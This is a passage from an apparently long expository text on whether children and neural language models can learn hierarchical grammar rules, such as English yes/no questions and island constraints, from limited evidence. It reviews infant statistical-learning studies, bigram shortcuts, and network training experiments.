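That inference is weak because it assumes that the two choices are equally hard and that children have no other evidence about questions. Empiricists claim that the structure of ordinary statements is also evidence. Legate and Yang observe that nearly every English sentence has a subject, yet children take three years to learn that subjects are obligatory. They take this as a sign that innate knowledge disrupts the relation between how often children hear the evidence and when they learn the rule. But if that relation is so easily disrupted, we can't infer much from one construction's frequency of 1.2 per cent about how much evidence another requires. The ages are also uncertain. Legate and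 Yang date the question rule to three years and two months, the age of the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment, but the younger half of the children in that experiment got most of their questions wrong.

The figure of 750 has its own problem, because it depends on what the child counts as an auxiliary. Nine of Nina's fourteen questions resemble "Where's the little red duck that Nonna sent you?", in which the relative clause has no audible auxiliary. A child who moves the first auxiliary they can hear would form this question correctly, so it counts against the linear rule only if the child analyses "sent" as a hidden "did send", as Chomsky's theory does. Legate and Yang note that two of the remaining five could be read as having "what" as their subject, in which case nothing has moved. That leaves three clear examples, or about 160 by the age of three.

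The amount of speech children hear is also uncertain. Estimates of the total by age five range from 6 million to 60 million words, or about 3,300 to 33,000 a day. Extrapolating Hart and Risley's rates to age five gives 17 million to 50 million. Families differ in how much they talk, and researchers differ in whether they count speech that a child overhears. At four words per sentence and Nina's rate of relevant questions, a child would hear 450 to 4,500 such questions by age five, or about 100 to 1,000 if only the clear examples count.

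Even 100 examples are plenty for an ideal learner, but they may not be enough for a child who often isn't listening and sometimes mishears. So the counts don't settle the argument, but they do rule out the claim that a person might live a whole life without hearing the evidence, at least if "where" questions are included.

Rare constructions can still be numerous in a large body of text, so a prediction that a language model will miss a rule because the evidence is rare should be based on a count of that evidence. A construction that appears once in a million sentences would appear about 50,000 times in a trillion words, assuming 20 words per sentence. The count also has to specify the rival rule precisely, because the same sentence can be evidence against one version of that rule and not another, as the example of Nina's duck shows.

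### What infants pick up in two minutes

Children might also learn from patterns that don't directly involve questions. Interest in this possibility grew after 1996, when Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether infants could find words in continuous speech. Speakers don't reliably pause between words, so an infant has to discover where one word ends and the next begins.

Saffran, Aslin and Newport played 24 eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made from four invented words: "tupiro", "golabu", "bidaku" and "padoti". (Half the infants heard a different set.) Each word occurred 45 times, in random order but never twice in a row. The voice was flat and there were no pauses, so the only clue to the words was how often one syllable followed another. The transitional probability from syllable $X$ to syllable $Y$ is

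$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{number of times } XY \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } X \text{ occurs}}$$

The syllable "bi" occurred 45 times and "da" followed it every time, so the transitional probability from "bi" to "da" is 45/45, or 1. The syllable "ku" ends the word "bidaku", and any of the three other words could come next. "Pa", which begins one of them, followed "ku" about 15 times, so the transitional probability from "ku" to "pa" is about 15/45, or 0.33. A drop in transitional probability therefore marks the end of a word.

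The researchers then played single three-syllable strings from a loudspeaker beside a blinking light and measured how long the infants looked towards the light. Infants listened for 7.97 seconds on average to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders they had never heard. A second, harder experiment, with 24 other infants and new words, compared words with "part-words" such as "pigola", which the infants had heard whenever "golatu" followed "daropi". These infants listened for 6.77 seconds on average to words and 7.60 seconds to part-words.

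The differences were less than a second, but they indicate that the infants had noticed more than which syllables occur together. Because part-words were also less frequent than words, the infants might have responded only to frequency. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, identified transitional probability as the statistic they used.

Saffran and colleagues' result made learning from experience look more powerful than many nativists had assumed, but it did not remove the need for a bias. Aslin and Saffran (2025) point out in *Statistical learning*, a review of the research since then, that any stream of input contains infinitely many statistics. An infant could track which syllable comes next, which comes two places later, or which follows a pause. They argue that evolved biases and earlier learning narrow down which statistics infants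 track. Once infants know some words, for example, they can start tracking which words follow which.

Transitional probabilities also don't cover syllables the infant has never heard, whereas a rule of grammar applies to new words. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds could learn more abstract patterns. Infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The test sentences, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", used only new syllables, so every transitional probability in them was zero. Infants looked for 9.0 seconds on average when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar.

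Two more experiments ruled out simpler explanations. One used syllables chosen so that infants couldn't rely on sequences of sound features, such as whether a consonant is voiced. The other compared AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain a repeated syllable, so an infant who only noticed repetition could not tell them apart. Across the three experiments, 46 of 48 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants have a second learning mechanism, which handles rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

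Later attempts to repeat the experiment failed. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) used the original syllable recordings with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories and found no difference in looking time. *ManyBabies 3* (2025), a much larger project, tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, using new recordings. It found strong evidence of no effect, and 30 of its 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. Geambașu and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of more than 60 related studies had found an effect overall, but also signs that researchers had left unsuccessful studies unpublished.

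Looking times are an indirect measure, so infants could learn a pattern without their looking times showing it. But the 1999 claim rested on them, and it is now much weaker than its fame suggests. Aslin and Saffran still cite the claim as evidence that infants generalise, without mentioning the failed replications.

### The word-pair shortcut

If infants can track which syllable follows which, older children can presumably do the same with words. Several researchers asked whether that would be enough to get complex questions right. In 2001 John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman trained a simple recurrent network, an early kind of neural network that reads one word at a time and predicts the next. The training sentences were artificial but modelled on speech to children, and they included simple questions, and statements with relative clauses, but no questions with a relative clause in the subject.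 After "Is the boy who", the network still expected a word like "is" rather than one like "smoking", which the linear rule would put there. It could have learned the hierarchical rule, or just what usually comes after "who".

In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen tried an even simpler learner, a bigram model, which uses only how likely each word is to follow the word before it. They trained it on roughly 10,000 sentences that mothers had said to children under two, none of which was a yes/no question with a relative clause in the subject. They tested it on minimal pairs of questions formed by the two rules, and it assigned the correct question a higher probability in more than 90% of the pairs.

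A bigram model has no phrases or clauses, so it can't represent the hierarchical rule. It is easy to see how it succeeds. "Is the man who is tall happy?" and "Is the man who tall is happy?" begin with the same word pairs, which cancel out when one probability is divided by the other. What remains is

$$\frac{P(\text{is} \mid \text{who})}{P(\text{tall} \mid \text{who})} \times \frac{P(\text{tall} \mid \text{is})}{P(\text{happy} \mid \text{is})} \times \frac{P(\text{happy} \mid \text{tall})}{P(\text{is} \mid \text{tall})}$$

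The middle factor is close to 1, because "tall" and "happy" are both ordinary words after "is". The first factor is much larger. Suppose "is" follows "who" a quarter of the time, and the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to "who tall", a pair absent from its training data. The first factor is then 2,500. Even if "tall is" were ten times as likely as "tall happy", the correct question would still be 250 times as probable as the incorrect one.

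"Who is" is common in speech to small children because adults often ask questions like "Who is that?" There "who" is a question word, but in "the man who is tall" it introduces a relative clause. English happens to use the same word for both, and "that" is ambiguous in a similar way. In 2008, Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues confirmed the original result but showed that the model depended on this coincidence. When they marked the two uses as different words, most of the model's success disappeared.

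The model also did badly on closely related questions. In "Is the man that Anna is helping happy?", the relative clause has its own subject, so the helpful pair "that is" does not occur. The model has to compare "Anna is" with "Anna helping", and neither pair may have been in its training data. It also did poorly on questions with "does". To prefer "Does the man who sings want tea?" to "Does the man who sing wants tea?", a learner has to know which verb belongs with "does", and word pairs hold little information about that. The model performed poorly on Dutch questions as well.

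English speakers form all these questions by the same rule. A learner that had acquired the rule might find some sentences harder than others, but it would not succeed on one type and fail on closely related types. Reali and Christiansen showed that ordinary speech contains indirect evidence that linguists had overlooked. Children may well use this evidence, since their errors seem to be sensitive to neighbouring words. But the evidence is about particular word sequences, and a learner that relied on it alone would not acquire adult grammar.

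So before crediting a language model with a rule, a forecaster should look for a shortcut that would pass the same test. One way is to give the test to a bigram model. If the bigram model passes, a larger model's good score is almost no evidence that it has the rule. The test then needs new items on which the shortcut and the rule give different answers, preferably from several constructions the rule covers. Researchers who remove the direct evidence from a model's training text also need this check. Reali and Christiansen's training sentences contained no examples of the disputed question type, and the shortcut still worked.

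## When the data fit two rules, which one does a network learn?

To find out which rule a network learns, researchers train it only on examples that fit both rules, then test it on sentences for which the rules give different answers. They have done this with thousands of small networks, mostly using English questions. Which rule a network learns depends on its design, what it is trained to predict, the other sentences in its data, how long training lasts, and chance.

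### The design of the test

A word-pair shortcut can often tell which of two questions is correct. It is much less use to a network that has to turn a statement into a question itself. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave networks this task. Each input was a statement followed by an instruction either to copy it or to turn it into a question. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with 75 words, and the training set left out one combination:

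| Statement | Copying | Forming a question |
|---|---|---|
| "The newts do see my yak" | Training | Training |
| "The newts do see my yak who does fly" | Training | Training |
| "The newts who don't fly do see my yak" | Training | Test only |

Both rules give the right question for the first two statements. For the third, the hierarchical rule gives "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" and the linear rule gives "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" The first word is enough to tell these questions apart, so the usual score is the percentage of test questions that begin with the main auxiliary. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

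A network might form questions correctly because of some quirk of that task, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task, changing a sentence from the past tense to the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "My zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb agrees with the subject, "zebra". A linear rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gives "swim". The training examples again fitted both rules. A network with a general preference for hierarchical rules should pass both tests.

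### Network design

The networks in this study had two parts, one that read the statement and one that wrote the output. McCoy and colleagues varied how the networks updated their memory after each word, comparing simple recurrent networks with two later designs, the GRU and the LSTM. They also varied attention, a mechanism that gives the writing part access to individual words of the input. They trained 100 copies of each version, and the table gives median scores for some of the versions.

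| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM, all three versions | 1–5% | 0–4% |
| Tree-structured | 99% | 94% |

Two of the ordinary networks mostly followed the hierarchical rule for questions, but neither did so for tense. Details with no obvious connection to grammar made a large difference. For example, a GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1, while an LSTM lets some of them grow. When McCoy and colleagues imposed the limit on an LSTM, its score on questions rose from 5 to 43 per cent, and when they removed the limit from a GRU, its score fell from 78 to 54 per cent. They suggest that letting the numbers grow makes it easier for a network to count words, which helps it apply a linear rule.

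Only the tree-structured network passed both tests. It combined words into phrases, and phrases into sentences, following a correct grammatical analysis that the researchers supplied. Both the structure and the analysis were necessary. An ordinary GRU that received the analysis as brackets in the text scored 35 per cent on questions and 0 on tense, and a tree-structured network with the wrong trees scored 5 and 7. The tree-structured network's design biased it against the linear rule, but it could still learn that rule if the training data required it.

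McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do, at least from text alone, may require built-in syntactic structure. That would have supported nativism, but in later experiments, networks with no built-in tree structure learned the hierarchical rule.

### Pretraining on ordinary text

The networks in the 2020 study knew nothing but the artificial sentences. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, started instead with transformers that developers had already pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, by having them reconstruct passages with parts missing or scrambled. They then trained these models on 100,000 of the ambiguous examples, about half of them copying. All the networks did well on new sentences of the familiar kinds, but they split sharply on the test questions:

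| Network | English questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 11% | 33% |
| Small transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 5% |
| T5 | 87% | – |
| BART | 96% | – |
| mT5 (multilingual T5) | 99% | 100% |
| mBART (multilingual BART) | 59% | 82% |

The pretrained models were also much larger, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test on the same models with their weights replaced by random numbers. None exceeded 50 per cent, even at its best point in training. The preference therefore came from the pretraining text and not from the network's size or depth.

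The pretraining text might have contained direct evidence of which rule is correct. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining data for statements next to the matching question. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fitted both rules, and estimated that mT5's whole training included about two pairs that distinguished the rules. But they counted only pairs, and a question like the one about the tall man is direct evidence even without its statement. mT5 was trained on roughly 3.8 billion English sentences, so if one in a million was such a question, its training included about 3,800 of them. The experiment shows that a network can carry a preference over from ordinary text to an artificial task, but not that it formed the preference without direct evidence.

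The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, pretrained small versions of T5 on different texts and gave them the same test. The model trained on five million words of speech to children scored 73 per cent. A hundred million words of web text produced a score of 67 per cent, and the same amount of Wikipedia produced only 27. Models trained on Wikipedia needed about a billion words to score well above 50 per cent. Adding speech to children to the web text did not help, so a forecaster can't assume that a model will learn from a good source just because its training data include it.

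### Speech to children gives mixed results

If speech to children is such good material, a language model trained on it should learn the question rule. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word on 9.6 million words of such speech. The networks learned well by the usual measure, perplexity, averaging about 20, compared with 24 for a model that looks only at the previous four words.

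Yedetore and colleagues then compared the probabilities the models gave to six versions of each test question. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both kinds of network most often gave the highest probability to questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" This differs from the correct version only in its first word, and to reject it a model has to connect that word with "try" at the end of the sentence. The correct version came first less often than all but one of the others. Even combined with the doubling error that children make ("Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?"), it came first only 26 or 27 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for choosing at random.

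In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 real examples. They nearly always chose the right first word for ordinary questions, but on the test questions they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Learning to predict the whole collection first helped the LSTMs slightly and made the transformers worse. With some pairs of auxiliaries, a network usually put the same one first wherever it stood in the statement. This fits neither rule, and linguists had hardly considered it. Forecasters who consider only the rules people think of may therefore miss the one a network learns.

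Yedetore and colleagues take their results to support the view that a learner needs a hierarchical bias, at least if it learns from words alone. That is hard to reconcile with Mueller and Linzen's 73 per cent, which came from fewer words of the same kind of speech. But Mueller and Linzen's network was deeper, learned by filling in gaps in text, and was later trained on 100,000 artificial examples, including copies of statements with a relative clause in the subject. Any of these differences could explain the different results. So Yedetore and colleagues showed that particular networks failed with particular training, which isn't good evidence about general-purpose learners as a group.

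### The rule can change late in training

Researchers usually stop training when a network no longer improves on new examples of the familiar kind. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) continued past that point, training transformers from scratch on McCoy and colleagues' two tasks for 300,000 steps. When training reached the point where earlier researchers had stopped, average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of sentences was below 40 per cent for questions and below 50 per cent for tense. By the end it had reached about 80 per cent, and some networks were nearly perfect. Accuracy on familiar sentences had levelled off long before and did not reflect this improvement.

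Murty and colleagues called this structural grokking, after earlier experiments in which networks first memorised answers to arithmetic problems and much later learned to solve new ones. Among networks with two to ten layers, it happened mostly in those of medium depth and rarely in the shallowest and deepest.

According to one study, earlier networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule because training stopped too soon and, in part, because the networks were too shallow or too deep. But long training is not sufficient. In another study, transformers trained for just as long on a different objective mostly failed to learn the rule.

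### What the network has to predict

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, including turning statements into questions in English and German. In language modelling, the network predicts every word of the statement and then every word of the question. In the sequence-to-sequence objective, which McCoy and colleagues had used, it reads the statement and its loss depends only on the question. The other three objectives were a version of language modelling that ignores errors on the statement, choosing between auxiliaries, and filling in blanks.

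Almost all the networks were close to perfect on familiar sentences, but only language modelling led to high scores on the test sentences of all five tasks. It averaged about 75 per cent for English questions, and some runs reached 100. A GRU also learned the hierarchical question rule when trained on language modelling but not when trained on the sequence-to-sequence objective, which undermines the earlier conclusion that a network needs trees. But the version of language modelling that ignores errors on the statement matched the full version on two tasks in some settings, and with twelve layers it learned the hierarchical rule for English questions in three runs out of five.

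Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting the statement helps with the question because a hierarchical grammar is simpler for predicting whole sentences, even though the linear rule may be simpler for choosing the first word of a question. For instance, a network that predicts "does" in "My walrus by the yaks does read" has to connect it with "walrus". A network that only has to copy the sentence after seeing it can produce "does" without making that connection.

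To test this idea, they scored grammars for simplicity and fit, as Perfors and colleagues had done, but for the simpler task of making a verb agree with its subject. They used two training sets, one with 120 types of sentence and the other with only 12. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
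| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word category in any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The scores are logarithms, so each grammar's total is its simplicity score plus its fit score. With 120 types, the linear grammar fits better by 23, but the hierarchical grammar is simpler by 252. The size principle heavily penalizes the grammar that allows any order, but with 12 types there is so little to describe that this grammar still scores best.

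Transformers trained on the 120 types scored nearly 100 per cent on the test sentences. Those trained on the 12 types scored about 50 per cent, which means they preferred neither rule, although both groups had seen 50,000 sentences. This agrees with the grammar scores, but two data sets for one task are not much evidence, and Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation. Someone who compared only the hierarchical and linear grammars would have wrongly predicted that the transformers trained on the 12 types would also learn the hierarchical rule.

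### Both rules in one network

A network can hold both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues examined a transformer after 15,000 training steps, when it scored 30 per cent on the test questions. They switched off different sets of its attention heads (the components that pass information between words) without changing any weights. This revealed one subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and scored 100 per cent, and another that followed the linear rule and scored 0. Both still handled the familiar questions. The linear subnetwork had appeared after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5 per cent. Both then remained for most of the training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

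This happened only when the data were ambiguous. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, the network learned that rule within a few thousand steps. They could no longer find a linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 search settings.

### Which sentences tip the balance

The training sets in these experiments are ambiguous only about questions. They also contain statements for the network to copy, and *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) showed that these statements strongly affect which rule it learns. Qin and colleagues trained transformers as language models with 50 random seeds for each mix of data. (A seed is a number that determines chance features of training, such as the network's starting weights.) The questions were the same in every mix, and every network answered the familiar ones perfectly.

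All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of the copying examples had a relative clause inside the subject, but networks strongly favoured that rule when all the examples had one. Linguists call this structure centre embedding because one clause interrupts another. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network has to keep track of "unicorn" across the interruption to predict "does". When nothing interrupts the main clause, word order alone is enough to predict the verb.

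The copying examples are thus indirect evidence about questions. Empiricists had argued that children could learn the question rule from ordinary statements, and here networks without built-in grammar do something similar. But whether a network uses this evidence depends on its training objective. McCoy and colleagues' training set also included centre-embedded statements to copy, yet most of their networks followed the linear rule.

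The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements fixed and changed how many different structures those statements had. With fewer than five structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to the structures they had seen but failed on others. With 50 or more, they reliably applied it to both. In between, training was unstable, with scores on the test questions repeatedly rising and falling while accuracy on familiar questions stayed constant.

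Adding useful data can therefore make a network generalise worse before it generalises better. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside language, in transformers trained on two rules for continuing a sequence. A little data for the second rule could stop a network from generalising the first, but with enough of it, the network could generalise the first rule from fewer examples than it would otherwise have needed.

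### The same training, different rules

Chance matters most when some training examples favour one rule and some favour the other. When 10 per cent of Qin and colleagues' copying examples favoured the linear rule and the rest the hierarchical one, some runs never settled. Those that did mostly ended with scores near 100 per cent or near 0, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Scores also varied widely in McCoy, Frank and Linzen's experiments, where the simple recurrent network with a median of 64 per cent ranged from 17 to 90 per cent across its 100 copies.

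These were small networks on artificial data, but the same thing happens with a pretrained model and real sentences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a widely used transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that gave the answer.

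On new examples of the kind they had trained on, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested whether the copies relied on the shortcut of answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer when "The doctor visited the lawyer" is followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs the copies scored anywhere from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Their scores were similar on most other types of test sentence, so the variation was concentrated where a shortcut and the grammar gave different answers.

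Later work suggests these are two distinct solutions, not just better and worse versions of one. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that copies that used syntax and copies that used the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss. Roughly, training would have to make a copy worse before it could turn one kind into the other.

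### What a forecaster needs besides the data

If the data settle which rule the network will learn, a forecaster needs to know little else. Ten thousand clear examples were enough to override whatever preference the network would otherwise have had. The forecaster should therefore first look for evidence that distinguishes the rules, including indirect evidence in other kinds of sentences. If the forecaster finds none, they also need to know the network's design, its objective and how long it will train, and even then can often give only the odds of each outcome.

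Those odds describe how often a training run produces each rule, and an average score across runs can hide them. An average of 75 per cent could mean that every network gets three questions in four right, or that three networks in four have the hierarchical rule and the rest have the linear one. The difference matters to someone who plans to use a single network. Good results on familiar examples don't help to show which rule a network learned, since in nearly all these experiments the networks that learned the wrong rule also did well on those examples.

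It is less clear how much of this applies to large language models. Yang and colleagues point out that most of the positive results on questions come from synthetic data, and Qin and colleagues warn that their own findings may not hold at larger scale. Qin and colleagues used transformers with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Ahuja and colleagues trained theirs on the same sentences 24 times. Large models are trained on far more varied text, and on most of it only a few times, so the late switch to the hierarchical rule and the unstable middle range may appear at different points, or not at all.

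Findings did not always carry over, even between the small experiments. In Murty and colleagues' study, the deepest networks, with ten layers, rarely learned the hierarchical rule. But Mueller and Linzen found that depth helped pretrained models more than width did, and their 16-layer version did almost as well as the best one. The test design is easier to reuse than the results because it works for any two rules that agree on the training data, including rival accounts of planetary orbits.

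A large model's pretraining text probably doesn't fit both question rules equally well, because it contains plenty of direct evidence about which is correct. Ties are more likely for things that rarely come up in the text, and in post-training, where the examples are fewer and narrower. The BERT copies are the closest parallel, since they shared all their pretraining and diverged only in the short training that followed. Developers usually can't afford to train a large model 100 times, so they see only one of the possible outcomes. Repeating just the last stage with different seeds is much cheaper and would show whether a behaviour depends on the seed.

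## How much of the disputed grammar do language models learn from a child's amount of text?

In the experiments on two competing rules, researchers chose training data that fitted both rules. Real speech isn't selected this way, and it may contain evidence that no linguist has noticed. Other researchers have therefore trained language models on about as much text as a child hears, then tested them on constructions that nativists think can't be learned from that amount without inborn grammar. The models learn some of these constructions but fail on others, including yes/no questions, the standard example in the debate.

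### What a success or a failure shows

If a learner without inborn linguistic biases learned the adult rule for some construction from the evidence a child gets, that would refute the nativist claim for that construction. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) quotes Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that human-level performance by "linguistically uninformed" networks would be "clear evidence limiting the scope" of the poverty of the stimulus argument. A failure would be much weaker evidence for the nativist claim, because a different learner might still succeed on the same text.

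Even when a language model learns the disputed grammar, the result needs careful interpretation. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes an ideal test, which would train a powerful learner with no bias towards the rule on text like a child's, then check directly whether it had acquired the rule. Language models meet none of these conditions fully. Nobody knows exactly what biases they have, but any relevant bias is more likely to help than to hinder, because engineers spent decades choosing designs that handle language well. Their text lacks intonation, gestures and the situation people are talking about, but they are usually trained on it several times. They also provide probabilities, which are only a rough guide to grammar because people do say ungrammatical things such as "the keys to the cabinet is".

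Few of the linguists who cite these models treat them as literal accounts of how children learn. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more charitable reading, in which the model stands in for another theory, one that gives the child weaker linguistic biases than nativists assume. If the model succeeds, that theory might too. But nobody has spelled the theory out, so it is hard to tell how good a stand-in the model is. People who want to forecast what language models learn don't have this problem, because they are studying the model itself.

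### Fillers, gaps and islands

One dispute concerns sentences with words like "who" and "what". In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" is understood as the person after "with", where nothing is pronounced. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. Each needs the other:

| | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| **"who"** | "I know who you talked with yesterday" | "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" (ungrammatical) |
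| **"that"** | "I know that you talked with yesterday" (ungrammatical) | "I know that you talked with Mary yesterday" |

Some phrases, called islands, can't contain a gap even when there is a filler. English speakers can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Islands suit the nativist argument because no one tells children about them.

In 2024 Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy reported that several networks, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, had learned both patterns. The networks assigned a higher probability to a gap after a filler, and a lower one when the gap would fall inside an island. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that learners without linguistic biases could acquire these constraints from text, and that the nativist argument therefore failed in this case.

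Lan and colleagues replied with cases in which a second gap makes an otherwise ungrammatical gap acceptable. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because the gap after "to" is inside an island. Removing "you" creates another gap and makes the sentence grammatical: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon." Linguists call the gap after "to" parasitic because it depends on the gap after "annoy". In across-the-board movement, both halves of a coordination need a gap, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to hug soon."

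To test parasitic gaps, Lan and colleagues compared two continuations of "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy". "Soon" leaves a gap and is correct, while "you" fills the gap and is wrong. A model's preference for the gap is

$$\Delta = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{you})}$$

The direct test is whether $\Delta$ is above zero. But "annoy you" is a common phrase and "annoy soon" isn't, so a model could fail this test even if the filler affected its predictions. The relative test is whether $\Delta$ is higher than after "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", which has no filler. A model that gives "you" 100 times the probability of "soon" in the sentence with "that", but only 10 times in the one with "who", fails the direct test and passes the relative one.

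Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of such items. GPT-3 passed the direct test on 41 per cent of the parasitic gaps and 72 per cent of the across-the-board items. No other model exceeded 18 per cent on the former or 30 per cent on the latter. Only GPT-3 and a similar model, GPT-J, did convincingly well on the relative test, and each was trained on more than 100 billion tokens, equivalent to over 10,000 years of listening.

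The models might have failed because they were weak, so Lan and colleagues took one of them, a transformer trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, and retrained it with 200 artificial sentences added. Half of these sentences had the filler and both gaps, and the other half had no filler or gaps.

| Test | Parasitic gaps, before and after | Across-the-board, before and after |
|---|---|---|
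| Direct | 1% → 5% | 14% → 36% |
| Relative | 14% → 66% | 57% → 97% |

Lan and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model had failed because Wikipedia contained too little evidence. The result shows that the network could respond to evidence when it got some. But the added sentences resembled the test sentences, and many of them began with "I know who John" and ended in "soon". Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass the relative test just by linking "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you", wherever they occur. The extra training would have taught that link. They also accept that the original text may contain other relevant evidence that a better learner could have used.

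In a reply to Lan and colleagues, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) blame the test sentences for the low scores. For example, "John's talking to" could also mean "John is talking to". Removing such items raised GPT-2's score on the direct test only from 5.6 to 7.0 per cent. On new sentences such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", GPT-2 passed the direct test 60 per cent of the time and the relative test 80 per cent. But there were only ten new items, so these scores are six and eight correct answers. The wrong continuation was also now always a name like "Anna", which is less common than "you", so the direct score could have risen without any knowledge of grammar. The reply is a good reason to distrust very low scores, but it doesn't show that a child's amount of text is enough,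 because GPT-2 has read far more than a child hears.

Ziv and colleagues later tested eight models, some of them trained on 10 or 100 million words. They added a third pattern: "Who did you say loves Sue?" is grammatical, but "Who did you say that loves Sue?" is not. On all three patterns every model except the largest, which had read about 9 trillion tokens, usually chose the wrong version. For this third pattern they cite a count of 11,308 utterances to children:

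| Questioned element | Without "that" | With "that" |
|---|---|---|
| Object ("Who did you say Sue loves?") | 159 | 2 |
| Subject ("Who did you say loves Sue?") | 13 | 0 |

The sample is too small for the zero to show that the ungrammatical form doesn't exist. When asking about objects, speakers included "that" about once for every 80 times they left it out. At the same rate, the 13 subject questions without "that" would lead us to expect only 13/80, or 0.16, examples with it. A child hears a hundred times as much speech, in which we would expect 16. If there were still none, an ideal learner would have good reason to exclude the form. The models trained on 100 million words probably had comparable evidence and didn't use it, so they may have lacked a way to connect the subject and object cases rather than the evidence.

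Much larger models do learn parasitic gaps. GPT-4's judgements of them in English are nearly perfect, according to *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025).

### Taking the evidence away

Filtered-corpus training tests whether a language model can learn a construction without seeing examples of it. Researchers delete every sentence that contains the construction, train a new model on the rest, and compare it with one trained on the full text. If the new model still handles the construction, it must have learned it from indirect evidence. This test is easy to run on a model but impossible with a child, because nobody can remove a construction from everything a child hears.

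Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald tested whether models trained on modest amounts of text learn the odd English construction in "a beautiful five days", where "a" precedes a plural. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) reports that the models learned it even when the text contained no examples. The models relied on related phrases, such as "a few days".

Abhinav Patil and colleagues did the same for fifteen grammatical phenomena, one at a time, with models trained on Wikipedia. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs. Accuracy usually fell only a little. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which includes this work, takes the small losses as a sign that the models generalise well from indirect evidence. Transformers predicted text better than LSTMs, but the LSTMs handled the missing constructions just as well, so perplexity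 was again a poor guide to what a model had learned.

These experiments show that indirect evidence exists, but not which sentences provide it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for those sentences using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's preferences would change if one training sentence counted for slightly more. For each of Patil's fifteen phenomena, they ranked about 2.4 million sentences, set aside the direct evidence, and trained new models without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the text. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

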